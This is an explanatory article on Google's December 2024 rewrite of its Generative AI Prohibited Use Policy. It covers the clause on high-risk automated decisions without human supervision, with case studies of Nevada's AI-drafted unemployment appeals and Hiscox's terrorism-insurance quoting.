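# Google's December 2024 Rewrite of Its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and the Rule on High-Risk Automated Decisions

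## What the policy is and whom it binds

On 17 December 2024, Google published a new version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which lists what people may not do with the tools in Google's products that generate text, images and other content. The previous version, from March 2023, prohibited automated decisions in fields such as employment, housing and insurance. The new version prohibits them only when they materially harm a person's rights and no human supervises them. In a blog post titled *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google presented the rewrite as a simplification that introduced no new policies.

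Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has twenty items under four headings: dangerous or illegal activity, attacks on security, sexual or hateful or violent content, and deception. Most of the items concern material that someone might generate or spread, such as phishing messages or harassment. The item on automated decisions, the last under the first heading, instead concerns what an organisation does to a person with a model's output.

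### A contract term that restricts the user

A list like this is usually called a usage policy. It is a term of a contract, and nearly all the duties in it fall on the user. Google's restrictions apply to "your interactions" with its generative AI, where "you" means whoever has accepted the terms. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe their own conduct, such as which dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do when a result is alarming. Statements of principles are also about the developer, but in looser language. Neither kind of document imposes duties on people who only use the developer's products.

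The policy is also not law, so breaching it is not necessarily illegal. But its first heading forbids any violation of applicable law, so a loan refusal that breaks a discrimination statute also breaches the policy, even if a person closely supervised the decision.

### How the policy enters a contract

The policy covers the Google products and services "that refer to this policy", so it binds users only through another document that they have accepted. That document varies by product. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) worked the same way and applied to services "that reference this policy".

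Google's general Terms of Service bind users of its consumer services to the policy. In the United States version that took effect on 30 July 2026, Google (2026) gives the policy as an example of the additional rules "that everyone using those services must follow". A person agrees to these terms by using a service, even without signing in. If the user is a business, an authorised representative must agree on its behalf.

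Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) used to contain the duty to comply with the policy, and users of the services concerned had to accept these terms in addition to the general ones. On 22 May 2024, Google extended the general terms to AI and retired the additional ones, except for business partners whose signed agreements refer to them. This change came about seven months before the policy rewrite and was unrelated to it.

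A bank that wants a model to sort loan applications is more likely to build on Google Cloud, Google's paid computing platform, than to paste applications into a consumer chatbot. Most of Google's fee-based enterprise products and developer interfaces have their own terms, according to its *List of services & service-specific additional terms*. On Google Cloud, the policy comes to bind the bank in three steps.

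1. The bank accepts the Google Cloud Terms of Service, typically with a click. In the edition of 13 October 2025, Google (2025) makes several other documents part of that agreement. One is the Acceptable Use Policy, or AUP, a list of forbidden uses for Google Cloud as a whole. Another is the Service Specific Terms, which add rules for particular products.
2. In section 20(c) of the Service Specific Terms, Google incorporates the Prohibited Use Policy into the AUP for generative AI services. (This was section 19 until Google renumbered the terms on 18 February 2026, so older references to 19(c) mean the same provision.)
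3. In section 3.3 of the Terms of Service, the bank promises not to use the services in violation of the AUP, and not to let its End Users do so.

Section 20(c) matters here because the AUP's own published list has no general rule on automated decisions. The closest items are a ban on violating the legal rights of others and, only for customers of Google's mapping platform, a ban on limiting access to "sensitive consumer opportunities" based on demographics. Without section 20(c), the AUP would require little of the bank on this subject beyond obeying the law.

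The same section incorporates the policy "as may be updated from time to time", so Google can change the rule in an existing contract without a new signature. Under the Terms of Service, material changes to the AUP normally take effect 30 days after Google posts them. The same period presumably applies to the policy, which is part of the AUP. A customer who dislikes the change can stop using the service. Large customers may be in a different position, because a signed order form overrides the AUP if the two conflict, and a customer who has signed an offline version of the agreement follows that version instead. Any terms such customers have negotiated about automated decisions are not public.

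The policy does not cover every model that Google makes. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which appeared a month before the rewrite, is a separate list for a family of medical models. Google Cloud also offers models under open-source licences or third-party terms, which have their own conditions. To determine whether the automated-decision clause applies to a system, one has to identify the model and the product first, and then find the terms.

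The policy's "high-risk domains" are different from the "High-Risk Activities" that the Google Cloud Terms of Service forbid. The domains are employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance and social welfare. High-Risk Activities are uses where a failure could lead to death, injury or damage to property or the environment, such as air traffic control. Refusing someone a tenancy falls within a high-risk domain but would not normally be a High-Risk Activity.

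### Google, the customer and the affected person

The automated-decision clause affects three parties. Google supplies the model, and the customer is the business, agency or developer that uses it under contract. The affected person is the applicant, tenant, patient or benefit claimant the decision is about. Only Google and the customer agree to the terms.

The AUP makes a customer responsible for how others use the services. The customer must not allow "any third parties or End Users" to use them in forbidden ways. This duty predates the rewrite and appears in the AUP of 6 February 2023 (Google, 2023). Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a Google model and sells it to employers. The software company is Google's customer, and the employers may never have read Google's terms. If an employer lets the tool reject candidates in a way the policy forbids, the software company has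 broken its agreement with Google. Whether the employer is also in breach depends on its own contract with the software company.

Google defines End Users as the individuals whom the customer permits to use the services. That includes a loan officer at the bank but usually not a loan applicant, although an applicant who types her details into the bank's chatbot might well count. Being an End User would help her little, because the bank makes its promises about End Users to Google.

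Google's terms do not let people affected by automated decisions enforce the policy. A third party can sometimes enforce a contract if the parties meant to give them that right. But the Google Cloud agreement "does not confer any benefits on any third party" unless it expressly provides otherwise, and nothing in the policy does so for these people. Google's general Terms of Service likewise create no legal rights for other people or organisations, even if they benefit from those terms.

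Suppose a bank's system refuses a woman a loan without human supervision, in clear breach of the clause. She cannot sue the bank for breaking its promise to Google or make Google enforce that promise. If she learns that a Google model was involved, she can complain to Google, which reserves the right to investigate possible violations of the AUP but does not commit to doing so. Google can also make exceptions to the policy, for instance where it finds that substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, and the policy gives her no part in that decision.

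Any claims she has against the bank, or conceivably against Google, come from discrimination, data protection or consumer credit law rather than from the policy, depending on where she lives. An agreement between two companies cannot sign those rights away on her behalf. California law governs the Google Cloud agreement by default, but under Google's *Regional Modifications* the governing law can change with the customer's billing address, and legal systems differ in how they treat outsiders to a contract. Even so, the exclusion of third-party benefits weakens any claim she might make under the agreement.

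The contract also determines who pays if she sues Google. The customer must defend Google and cover the damages when a third party's claim arises from a use that breaches the AUP, and the usual liability cap of twelve months of fees does not apply to this obligation. A narrower ban probably shifts very little of the cost back to Google, because the customer owes the same protection for claims that arise from any application it has built on the platform, even without a breach. A bank that builds its own loan-screening program on Google Cloud therefore carries most of the legal risk under either version of the policy, unless the claim stems from Google's own breach of the agreement.

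### Automated decisions and the place of the human

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a system makes or largely determines. In a simple lending case, a bank sends an applicant's income and repayment history to a model, the model returns "decline", and the bank's software emails the refusal without any employee having looked at the file.

Hiring shows why the definition needs the words "largely determines". Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a model ranks their CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and picks one. A human chose who got the job, but the ranking eliminated the other 380 applicants without anyone at the company reading their CVs. People can disagree about whether this is an automated decision, and about whether any decision with a human reviewer can be. The answer depends largely on what the human does and when, so it helps to distinguish three arrangements.

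The system may decide alone, as in the bank's emailed refusal. The model's output takes effect without anyone taking part in the individual case, although people chose the model and set the threshold.

In another arrangement, the system recommends and a person decides. The model may mark a loan application "decline" and give reasons, but nothing happens to the applicant until a loan officer approves or refuses it. Google requires roughly this for one of its own products, a service that helps banks detect money laundering. Section 30 of the Service Specific Terms requires the customer to put the outputs through "human oversight, investigation, and evaluation by trained AML compliance personnel" (AML stands for anti-money-laundering), but it does not specify what the training must cover. An officer who has only a few seconds per file and accepts every recommendation makes the decision only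 formally.

In the remaining arrangement, the system decides and a person can review the decision afterwards. The refusal goes out at once, and an employee looks at the case only if the applicant appeals or a routine check selects it. If no one reviews the refusal, it stands, whereas a recommendation leaves the application pending until an officer acts. Having officers decide takes staff time for every application, but this arrangement takes it only for the cases that come back. An applicant who does not know she can appeal, or who gives up, gets the same treatment as if the system had decided alone.

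Google sells tools that fit any of these. Its Service Specific Terms define AI agents as systems that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf "in a supervised or autonomous manner". The terms make the customer solely responsible for "exercising judgment and supervision" when it uses an agent in live operations, and Google leaves the customer to choose the human supervisor.

The 2024 policy permits otherwise banned high-risk automated decisions if they are made under human supervision, but it does not define human supervision. A bank breaks the rule if its system alone makes decisions that materially harm applicants' rights. It seems to comply if its officers weigh each recommendation. The policy does not make clear whether a bank complies if it sends out refusals automatically and keeps two employees to handle appeals.

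## The 2023 text and the decisions customers automated under it

The policy that Google published on 14 March 2023 forbade "automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being" and did not mention human supervision. Its examples of such domains were the same seven that the 2024 text names, from employment to social welfare.

These seven fields were only examples, so the clause could also cover others, such as university admissions. The word "affect" meant that a decision did not have to harm anyone to come under the clause, which therefore applied to a bank that let a model approve a mortgage as well as to one that let it refuse a mortgage. Google did not define "automated" or explain "material or individual rights", which may have meant something like property rights and personal rights.

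### A rule about decisions in a list about deception

The 2023 text had three headings, which covered dangerous, illegal or malicious activities; content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead"; and sexually explicit content. The automated-decision clause was the last of four items under the second heading. The other three prohibited passing off generated content as a human's work, impersonating someone without saying so, and making misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health or finance.

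The clause on automated decisions is in a strange place. Read with its heading, it prohibits users from generating and distributing misleading content, "including" making automated decisions about housing. But a letter that refuses someone a tenancy can be honest. The applicant is more likely to complain that the decision was wrong, or that nobody looked at her file.

People may have overlooked the clause partly because of its placement. Six days after the policy appeared, Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features* (2023) quoted the item on misleading claims of expertise, which search specialists had picked up on Twitter. The article listed several other prohibitions but left out automated decisions. This is weak evidence of how people understood the clause, since the site's readers work on getting web pages to rank in Google Search and had little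 reason to think about loans or tenancies.

### Three readings of the clause

On the broadest reading, the clause banned customers from letting a model make or largely determine a decision in these fields, even if a person reviewed it. The main argument for this reading is that Google wrote no exception for reviewed decisions, although a note in the same policy exempted scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work from the ban on sexually explicit content.

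A flat ban would also have been cautious in March 2023, when Google was only starting to offer such models to the public, but it would have been hard to apply. A doctor who asks a model to summarise an article and then chooses a treatment herself has not made an automated decision by any sensible definition, while a loan officer who reads a model's recommendation and nearly always follows it might have. To tell these cases apart, Google would have to know how much weight a customer's staff gave to the output, which it could rarely see.

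Alternatively, "automated" may already have meant "without a human". People often use the word this way. If an officer approves a loan after reading a model's recommendation, most people would say that the officer decided. On this reading, the clause needed no exception for human review because a reviewed decision was not automated.

Legal usage counts somewhat against this. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and "solely" would be unnecessary if "automated" already excluded any human part. Google did not use the word, but its absence is weak evidence because the text is loosely worded and lists housing decisions as a kind of misleading content.

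The heading suggests a much narrower rule that prohibits only automated decisions that deceive someone. Lawyers often interpret an item in a list by the items around it, and here the neighbouring items all concern deception. The document's grammar also supports this reading, since everything under the heading is supposed to be an example of what the heading describes.

The clause would then add almost nothing. It might cover a landlord who has a model reject tenants and signs the letters with an invented employee's name, but the other items under the heading already cover most of that conduct. Those items also mention deception explicitly, since two end with "in order to deceive" and the third begins with "misleading", while the automated-decision clause has no such wording. The fields it lists also make more sense for a rule about decisions, because an unfair refusal in housing, insurance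 or social welfare can do serious damage. When Google rewrote the policy in 2024, it moved the clause to the heading on dangerous or illegal activity. That suggests the clause had been in the wrong place, although a later edit cannot settle what the earlier text meant.

The readings give different answers for a bank that uses a model on loan applications:

| What the bank does | Flat ban | Ban only without a human | Ban only on deception |
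|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses loans on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the bank deceives no one |
| The model recommends and an officer decides | Forbidden if the recommendation largely determines the result | Allowed, unless the officer's part is a formality | Allowed if the bank deceives no one |
| The model refuses and an officer hears appeals | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed if the bank deceives no one |

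In a dispute, the bank would have had an extra argument for a narrow reading, because courts often resolve real ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. This matters less when a large customer has negotiated its own terms.

Even under a narrow reading, the bank would still have been bound by another item in the 2023 text, which prohibited generating content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly impacts related to protected characteristics. If a model's recommendations were biased against one ethnic group, the bank could have breached that item even with an officer approving every refusal.

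The grammar supports the deception reading, but that reading is the least plausible account of what Google wanted. The text alone is not enough to choose between the other two. The systems customers built with Google's help while the clause was in force provide some further evidence.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

The best-documented project from this period belongs to Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which runs the state's unemployment insurance. Unemployment benefits fall under social welfare, one of the fields Google named in the clause. When someone appeals a benefits decision, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and writes a ruling.

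The pandemic overwhelmed this process. Weekly claims rose from a normal 20,000 to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000 cases, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). DETR's talks with Google began with a sales call in 2023, and over the following months the agency ran dozens of tests on hearing transcripts. The state's Board of Examiners, made up of the governor, attorney general and secretary of state, approved a contract in August 2024.

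Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* put the contract at $1 million, while Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) put it at roughly $1.38 million. By March 2026, the project's total price was $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. These figures may cover different stages of the work.

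#### How the system drafts a ruling

DETR holds its hearings over Zoom. The transcript and the documents in evidence go to a model on Vertex AI Studio, a Google Cloud service that developers use to adapt models to particular tasks. The software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and previous appeals for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make the output more accurate than the model's training alone would, but the model can still use the wrong passage or use the right one incorrectly.

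The model then drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one referee reviews the draft, and signs and issues it if they agree. Otherwise, the referee revises it and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

Disagreeing therefore takes more work than agreeing. The investigation could help DETR find faults in the model, but the extra work also gives a referee with a long queue of cases a reason to sign.

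Reporters have described the model's output both as a "ruling" that an employee checks and as a "recommendation" to a referee. The workflow looks much the same either way, but how long the referee's part takes is disputed.

#### How much time it saves

Before the contract, DETR's information technology administrator, Carl Stanfield, said that writing a decision took three hours on average and that the AI could issue one within five minutes. The Nevada Independent reported his estimate in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The comparison is not quite fair because only the three-hour figure included a person's review of the hearing.

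In May 2025 Stanfield gave Route Fifty a fuller estimate of two minutes for the model and three to five more for the referee. But in March 2026 a DETR spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes. The agency's estimate for the process without AI had also widened, and now ranged from 10 minutes for a simple case to several hours for a complex one.

With these later figures, a three-hour case would take at most about 35 minutes, which is still a saving of roughly 80 per cent. A simple case could take longer than before, because a referee who can write a ruling in 10 minutes would spend five minutes waiting for a draft and 10 more checking it.

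Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo, "The time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory." Michele Evermore, a former official at the US Department of Labor, worried about referees who only have to tick a box while their managers press them to clear a backlog.

Stanfield had a partial answer to this. The referees "participated in that hearing", so they know what to look for in a draft. Unlike a loan officer who first sees an application next to the model's verdict, a referee who remembers a witness saying she resigned should notice if the draft says she was dismissed.

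Stanfield also praised the tool for finding legal provisions that a referee may never have seen. The referee's memory of the hearing is no help in checking these, so someone has to look up each provision and confirm that it applies. In DETR's tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law. It also failed to gather information from all the documents in some appeals. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both problems.

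#### The safeguards and the objections to them

DETR's main safeguard is that a referee must approve every ruling before it goes out. The contract also requires the tool's decisions to be correct in 90 per cent of cases, as judged by state workers, though the state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. At exactly 90 per cent, referees would have to find 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals.

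A governance committee was to meet weekly while DETR adjusted the model, and quarterly after launch, to look for bias and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Other terms protect the data in claimants' appeals files, which can include social security numbers and health and financial details. A DETR spokesperson said Google would have no access to personally identifiable information and could not use confidential data for other purposes. The data stays in the continental United States, and the state controls the encryption keys.

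These measures persuaded Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, that Google's platform was secure. He was less comfortable with how DETR would use it, because reviewers could accept the model's output when they should question it, a tendency called automation bias. When Gizmodo raised the concern in 2024, a Google spokesperson replied that the company helps customers "identify and address any potential bias" and comply with the law, but did not explain how Google or DETR would keep a referee from signing a bad draft.

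A mistake that gets past the referee may be hard to undo. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a ruling that contains an invented fact, a court may not be able to overturn it. Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who had tested legal research tools of the same general design, added that it could be difficult to trace an error to its source afterwards. In his study, those tools gave incorrect or misleading answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. They were commercial products from 2024 that answered research questions, so the rate does not apply directly to Nevada's system.

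Some lawmakers objected to the arrangement itself. Claimants do not have to consent before their appeal goes through the system, and state senator Dina Neal said Nevada was contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. Senator Skip Daly expected reliance on the system to grow: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

There is also a good case for trying the system, because slow appeals hurt people who are waiting for money, and tired or hurried referees make mistakes too. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation in Colorado and at the Department of Labor, thought the project could be worthwhile if claimants got paid faster, DETR watched for hallucinations, and referees had enough time to review cases thoroughly. She wanted agencies to deploy such tools only after confirming that they were at least as good as a human.

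#### Whether DETR has used it on real appeals

In 2024, DETR expected to launch the system within months. Two accounts from 2025 describe it as working. Route Fifty reported that the project had made the process four times faster and that the backlog was "pretty much caught up". Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for an award for state technology projects, claimed that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 per cent.

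The Nevada Independent's March 2026 report contradicts both. According to the report, DETR had been testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", after disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. Sewell said that teaching the system to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought".

The later account is more believable, because an agency has little reason to invent a delay, while an award entry is written to impress. The 2025 figures may have come from tests. The system also can't have done much to clear the backlog, since Sewell had told Gizmodo in September 2024 that it was already down from more than 40,000 cases to fewer than 5,000. *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says that DETR has rolled out the tool and that claimants cannot opt out. That may be accurate, or it may be a loose restatement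 of earlier news that the rollout was about to begin.

If the March 2026 account is right, DETR signed the contract under the 2023 text but did not use the system to decide any real appeals before Google rewrote the clause. A test on a closed case doesn't affect anyone's benefits, so the agency probably did not break the clause under any of the three readings.

#### What the project suggests about the clause

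The planned workflow fits best with a ban that applied only when no human took part. The clause would then not cover the system, because a referee hears the witnesses and signs each ruling. Under a flat ban, live use would have seriously risked a breach, especially if referees approved nearly every draft after a few minutes. The deception reading would have allowed live use. Claimants may not know that a model drafted their ruling, but not telling them is different from falsely claiming that a person wrote it.

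Google's part in the project is evidence that its policy did not ban systems for deciding benefit appeals outright, since a company would be unlikely to pitch, test and sell a system that its own policy prohibited. But the sales team may not have consulted the policy, or a signed agreement with the state could have overridden it. The reports in Gizmodo and The Nevada Independent do not mention the policy.

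### Hiscox's terrorism insurance quotes

Before the rewrite, the specialist insurer Hiscox used a Google model on live business in an underwriting project. Underwriters assess a risk and decide whether to insure it and at what price. In the London market, several insurers often share a large risk, and the lead underwriter sets terms that the others can follow.

Hiscox and Google Cloud announced a proof of concept for sabotage and terrorism insurance in December 2023. According to FF News, the system extracted information from the emails in which brokers submit risks, a job that could take up to three days by hand. Hiscox said its underwriters could produce a quote in three minutes with AI in parts of the process, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

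The system went live in August 2024, four months before Google changed the clause. Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2024) described a limited start with renewals from the United States and Canada. A renewal is an easier case than a new customer because the insurer has already accepted the risk at least once.

It is less clear what the underwriters still did. Hiscox had "removed the manual elements of the underwriting process", according to CIR Magazine's *Hiscox unveils GenAI-enhanced underwriting for terrorism risks*. Google's Gemini model assessed the risks within the scheme, and the system generated an email for the broker. That sounds like a decision without a human, but in statements carried by Reinsurance News, Google Cloud's Graham Drury spoke of an "augmented underwriting model" and Hiscox's Kate Markham of freeing underwriters for more complex risks. An underwriter may have approved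 each email before it went out, or handled only the cases the system could not.

If an underwriter approved each quote, the project fits the same reading as Nevada's. If the quotes went out without that approval, even a ban limited to decisions made without a human would seem to cover them, since Google named insurance as one of the fields. The deception reading would allow the system either way.

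Hiscox could have argued that the clause did not apply to terrorism insurance, because the customers are mostly businesses, which use brokers and can ask another insurer for a better price. A company quoted a high price to insure an office block is in a very different position from a family that cannot insure its home. But the 2023 text listed "insurance" without separating commercial policies from personal ones, so this argument would have had to rest on the vague words about rights and well-being.

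## The clause of December 2024, word by word

Hiscox would have had a stronger argument under the 2024 text, because the automated-decision clause now depends on what a decision does to an individual. It bans automated decisions with "a material detrimental impact on individual rights" if customers make them "without human supervision" and "in high-risk domains". A decision must therefore meet four conditions before the ban applies:

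1. It is automated.
2. It has a material detrimental impact on individual rights.
3. No human supervises it.
4. It falls in a high-risk domain.

If any of these is missing, the clause permits the decision, although the rest of the policy still applies. A model may approve a mortgage on its own, because an approval doesn't normally harm anyone's rights. A games company may let software close a player's account, even if the player loses hundreds of dollars in purchases, because gaming is unlikely to count as a high-risk domain. Nevada may use a model to draft benefit denials, as long as the referee's role in each ruling counts as supervision.

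Google announced that the update brought no new policies, but the wording on automated decisions changed in almost every respect except the list of fields:

| | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Example fields | Employment, healthcare, finance, legal, housing, insurance, social welfare | The same seven |
| What is at stake | "Material or individual rights or well-being" | "Individual rights" |
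| Harm | Not required | Required, and it must be material |
| Human supervision | Not mentioned | Lifts the ban |
| Heading | Misleading content | Dangerous or illegal activities |
| Separate line on unfair or adverse impacts | Yes | No |
| Exceptions | Only for sexually explicit content | Possible for any item |

Read literally, the 2023 text covered even a model choosing a time for a flat viewing. The 2024 text covers only decisions that themselves cause harm.

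### An earlier version in Google Cloud's preview terms

Google had used most of this wording before. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2023), dated 24 April, customers trying out unfinished products could not make automated decisions with a material detrimental impact on individual rights "without appropriate human supervision". The 2024 clause omits "appropriate" and adds a list of fields. Google Cloud kept the line in its 11 May edition. By 25 September, it had removed the line and incorporated the Prohibited Use Policy instead, so the policy's 2023 text applied to these customers.

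The line probably had little practical effect, since the same terms prohibited customers from using preview products in production or disclosing the output to third parties. But it shows that within six weeks of publishing the 2023 text, Google was writing elsewhere about automated decisions that a person supervises. This is some evidence that "automated" in the 2023 text did not already mean "without a human". It also suggests that Google had no objection in principle to supervised decisions, whatever the 2023 text implied.

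### What counts as automated

The 2024 text does not define "automated" either. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the everyday meaning in its public guidance, *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, which describes automated decisions as those made "without people being involved". If Google meant the same, the words "without human supervision" would be redundant, because a decision that involves no people has no human supervisor.

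People who interpret contracts usually try to read them so that no phrase is redundant. One way to do that here is to read "automated" as including decisions in which a person takes part, such as a loan officer's approval of a model's recommendation. Another is to say that no person takes part in the individual decision, but someone may supervise the system from outside, such as an engineer who watches the refusal rate and can switch the model off. Supervision is much easier under the second interpretation, because the engineer doesn't need to open any applicant's file.

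Under either interpretation, a bank complies with the clause if an officer properly considers each refusal, because the decision is then either not automated or automated with supervision. The harder cases involve a person who takes part without supervising anything. For example, a clerk might copy the model's refusals into letters and post them. Because she is involved in every decision, the bank could argue that none of them is automated under the ICO's everyday definition and that the clause does not apply. The argument is weak because she has no influence on the result, but Google's wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

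Such mixed arrangements are common. *When Is a Decision Automated*, an article on public decisions about migration and asylum, argues that legal definitions fit them poorly because many systems assist officials rather than replace them. It proposes supplementing the idea of an "automated decision" with a classification of what the systems do. Google's clause still relies on that idea, but because of the supervision condition, whether a decision counts as automated matters less than it did under a flat ban.

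### Harm to individual rights

The second condition excludes favourable decisions and, through the word "material", presumably trivial harms. A customer has to judge what is material before it uses the model, when it knows little about the people affected. A rejection from one warehouse may matter far more to someone in a town with one employer than to someone who has applied to fifty. Rejections that look minor individually may also add up if several employers use the same model and it rejects the same person each time.

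"Individual" probably excludes companies, so Hiscox's quotes to businesses would not come under the clause at all, even if no underwriter saw them.

It is less clear which rights Google means. Few people have a legal right to a particular job, flat or loan. But many countries forbid employers and landlords from turning someone away because of race, and a claimant who meets the conditions for unemployment benefit is usually entitled to it. If "individual rights" covers only legal rights of this kind, the clause might not apply when a model rejects a qualified applicant because it misread her CV.

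A broader reading would also cover people's access to work, housing and other important things. One good reason to prefer it is that another item under the same heading already forbids content that "violates the rights of others", so a clause about legal rights alone would add little. Another is that people rarely have a right to a favourable decision in several of the seven fields, so the clause would hardly ever apply there under the narrow reading. However, Google deleted "well-being", the word that most naturally covered someone who loses a job opportunity without losing a legal right.

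The broader reading seems more likely to deserve a customer's attention in practice, since a company relying on the narrow one has to be confident that Google and a court would agree with it.

### High-risk domains and the new heading

The seven fields are still only examples. The 2023 text gave customers a rough test for unlisted fields, which was whether the field affected people's rights or well-being. The term "high-risk" provides no test, so a university that automates admissions would have to reason by analogy with the named fields.

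The clause is now listed among dangerous or illegal activities, and Google probably regards a harmful decision made without supervision as dangerous in itself. A customer could argue instead, in a variant of the old argument about deception, that the clause covers only decisions that are dangerous or illegal for some other reason. This is unconvincing because the heading already forbids every violation of applicable law, so a clause confined to illegal decisions would be pointless.

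The move has not fixed the clause's grammar. Each item under the heading follows on from the words "generating or distributing content that", so the clause literally refers to content that "makes automated decisions". A model's output can determine a decision, but the customer's software or staff normally carry it out. Customers would be unwise to treat the literal wording as a loophole, because read that way the clause would cover almost nothing.

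### What the supervision condition leaves open

In ordinary English, supervising is looser than approving. A shop manager supervises the cashiers without checking every sale. Google chose a word that could describe a loan officer who reads every file, but also a manager who looks at monthly totals. It leaves at least four matters undefined:

- Who supervises. The person could be a trained loan officer, a contractor or the engineer who built the system. Google sets no requirement for knowledge of the field or independence from whoever wants the work done quickly.
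- When they do it. Someone could check each decision before it takes effect, watch the system as it runs, or look at decisions after affected people have received them.
- With what authority. An employee who can see a bad refusal but cannot reverse it might be supervising only in name.
- How much they look at. The clause does not say whether a person has to see every harmful decision or only a sample.

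The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets a stricter standard. EDPS (2025) defines human oversight as the "active involvement of at least one human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. This definition specifies the authority a human overseer needs, and it would probably exclude the clerk who posts the letters. It leaves the timing of oversight open, because EDPS recognises oversight both before deployment and while a system is running.

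Google's clause is about making decisions without supervision, which suggests that someone must supervise while the customer is making them. If testing before launch were enough, almost any competently built system would comply and the condition would mean very little. It is still unclear whether the supervisor must look at each case.

Google's own Document AI Human-in-the-Loop shows how selective human checking can be. It let people correct data software had extracted from documents before a business used the data. According to Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview*, the product had filters "to limit the number of documents" people saw, based on the software's confidence. The reviewers could be the customer's employees or a partner's workforce, and the interface had features to reduce the time they spent on each document. Google Cloud scheduled the product's withdrawal for 16 January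 2025, a month after the policy rewrite.

This is only weak evidence about the policy, because checking whether software has read an invoice correctly is different from deciding whether someone should lose a benefit, and the clause does not use the phrase "human-in-the-loop". Still, the evidence makes it harder to assume that Google thinks human involvement always means a person looks at everything. With filters of this kind, there is also the weakness that nobody sees the cases where the software is confident and wrong.

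The earlier preview terms included the word "appropriate", which would have helped with some of these questions. The word is vague, but it would let Google object that a supervisor was too rushed or too junior for the decisions in front of her. Without it, a customer can argue that any real supervision, however minimal, meets the condition. Google still used the word in February 2025, when it promised "appropriate human oversight" in its revised AI Principles, which concern its own conduct, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*.

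### A recruiter and 1,000 applicants

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for a job. A Google model reads them, rejects 800 and passes 200 to a recruiter, who interviews some of the remaining applicants and hires one. The clause names employment as one of its fields, and the model alone chose which 800 to reject. This example also assumes that rejection counts as a material detrimental impact on the applicants' rights, because otherwise the clause would permit all of the arrangements below.

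At first, nobody reviews the 800 rejections, so the employer most likely breaches the clause. The employer could say that the recruiter supervises the whole hiring process because she makes the final choice, but her work on the 200 applicants the model selected does not supervise its decisions about the other 800. If the model rejected everyone with a two-year career gap, she would see no file that showed it.

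Now suppose she checks a random 5 per cent of the 800 rejections. She reads 40 applications, which takes 20 minutes at 30 seconds each, and no one reads the other 760. A sample this size is good for finding common mistakes. If the model wrongly rejected 80 of the 800, she could expect about four of them in her sample, and would almost certainly have at least one.

It is much worse at finding rare ones. If the model fails to recognise a foreign nursing qualification and wrongly rejects the eight applicants who have it, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them is in the sample. If one is, the recruiter can put that applicant back on the list, which leaves the other seven still rejected, or she can have someone correct the fault and run all the applications again.

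If the clause requires supervision of the system, the employer can reasonably argue that the sample satisfies it, provided the recruiter can act on what she finds. If it requires supervision of each harmful decision, the employer has supervised 40 and left 760 unsupervised. The wording slightly favours the second reading, because "without human supervision" belongs to a clause about decisions and does not mention systems. But people also use "supervision" for partial checks, so an employer could rely on that meaning in good faith.

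Finally, suppose the recruiter looks at all 800. At 30 seconds each, this takes her six hours and 40 minutes. If she can overrule the model, the employer has a strong argument that it complies. But the employer also loses much of the benefit it wanted from the model, since she now looks at all 1,000 applicants.

The employer can shorten the review by hurrying her. At five seconds each, the 800 take about 67 minutes, but she can do little more than glance at a name and a job title. Google sets no minimum review time, so the employer can still say that a human supervised every rejection. She would have learned more from reading 40 carefully, even though reviewing all 800 looks better under the clause.

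### A lender that reviews only refusals

A lender can organise the work the other way round. Suppose it receives 1,000 loan applications and its model approves 700 without anyone looking at them. The other 300 go to a loan officer, who must consider each file and agree before the applicant is refused. At five minutes per file, this takes 25 hours.

This arrangement fits the 2024 text much better than the recruiter's original one does. The approvals need no supervision because they normally harm no one, and a person supervises every refusal. A flat ban in the 2023 text would have prohibited the automatic approvals, and perhaps also the refusals if the officer nearly always followed the model.

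The recruiter focuses on applicants who benefit from the model's output, while the loan officer focuses on those who lose out. The clause favours the loan officer's approach, which takes less work for a lender that refuses 30 per cent of applicants than for an employer that rejects nearly everyone. Companies that refuse most people therefore have the strongest reason to look for a looser meaning of supervision.

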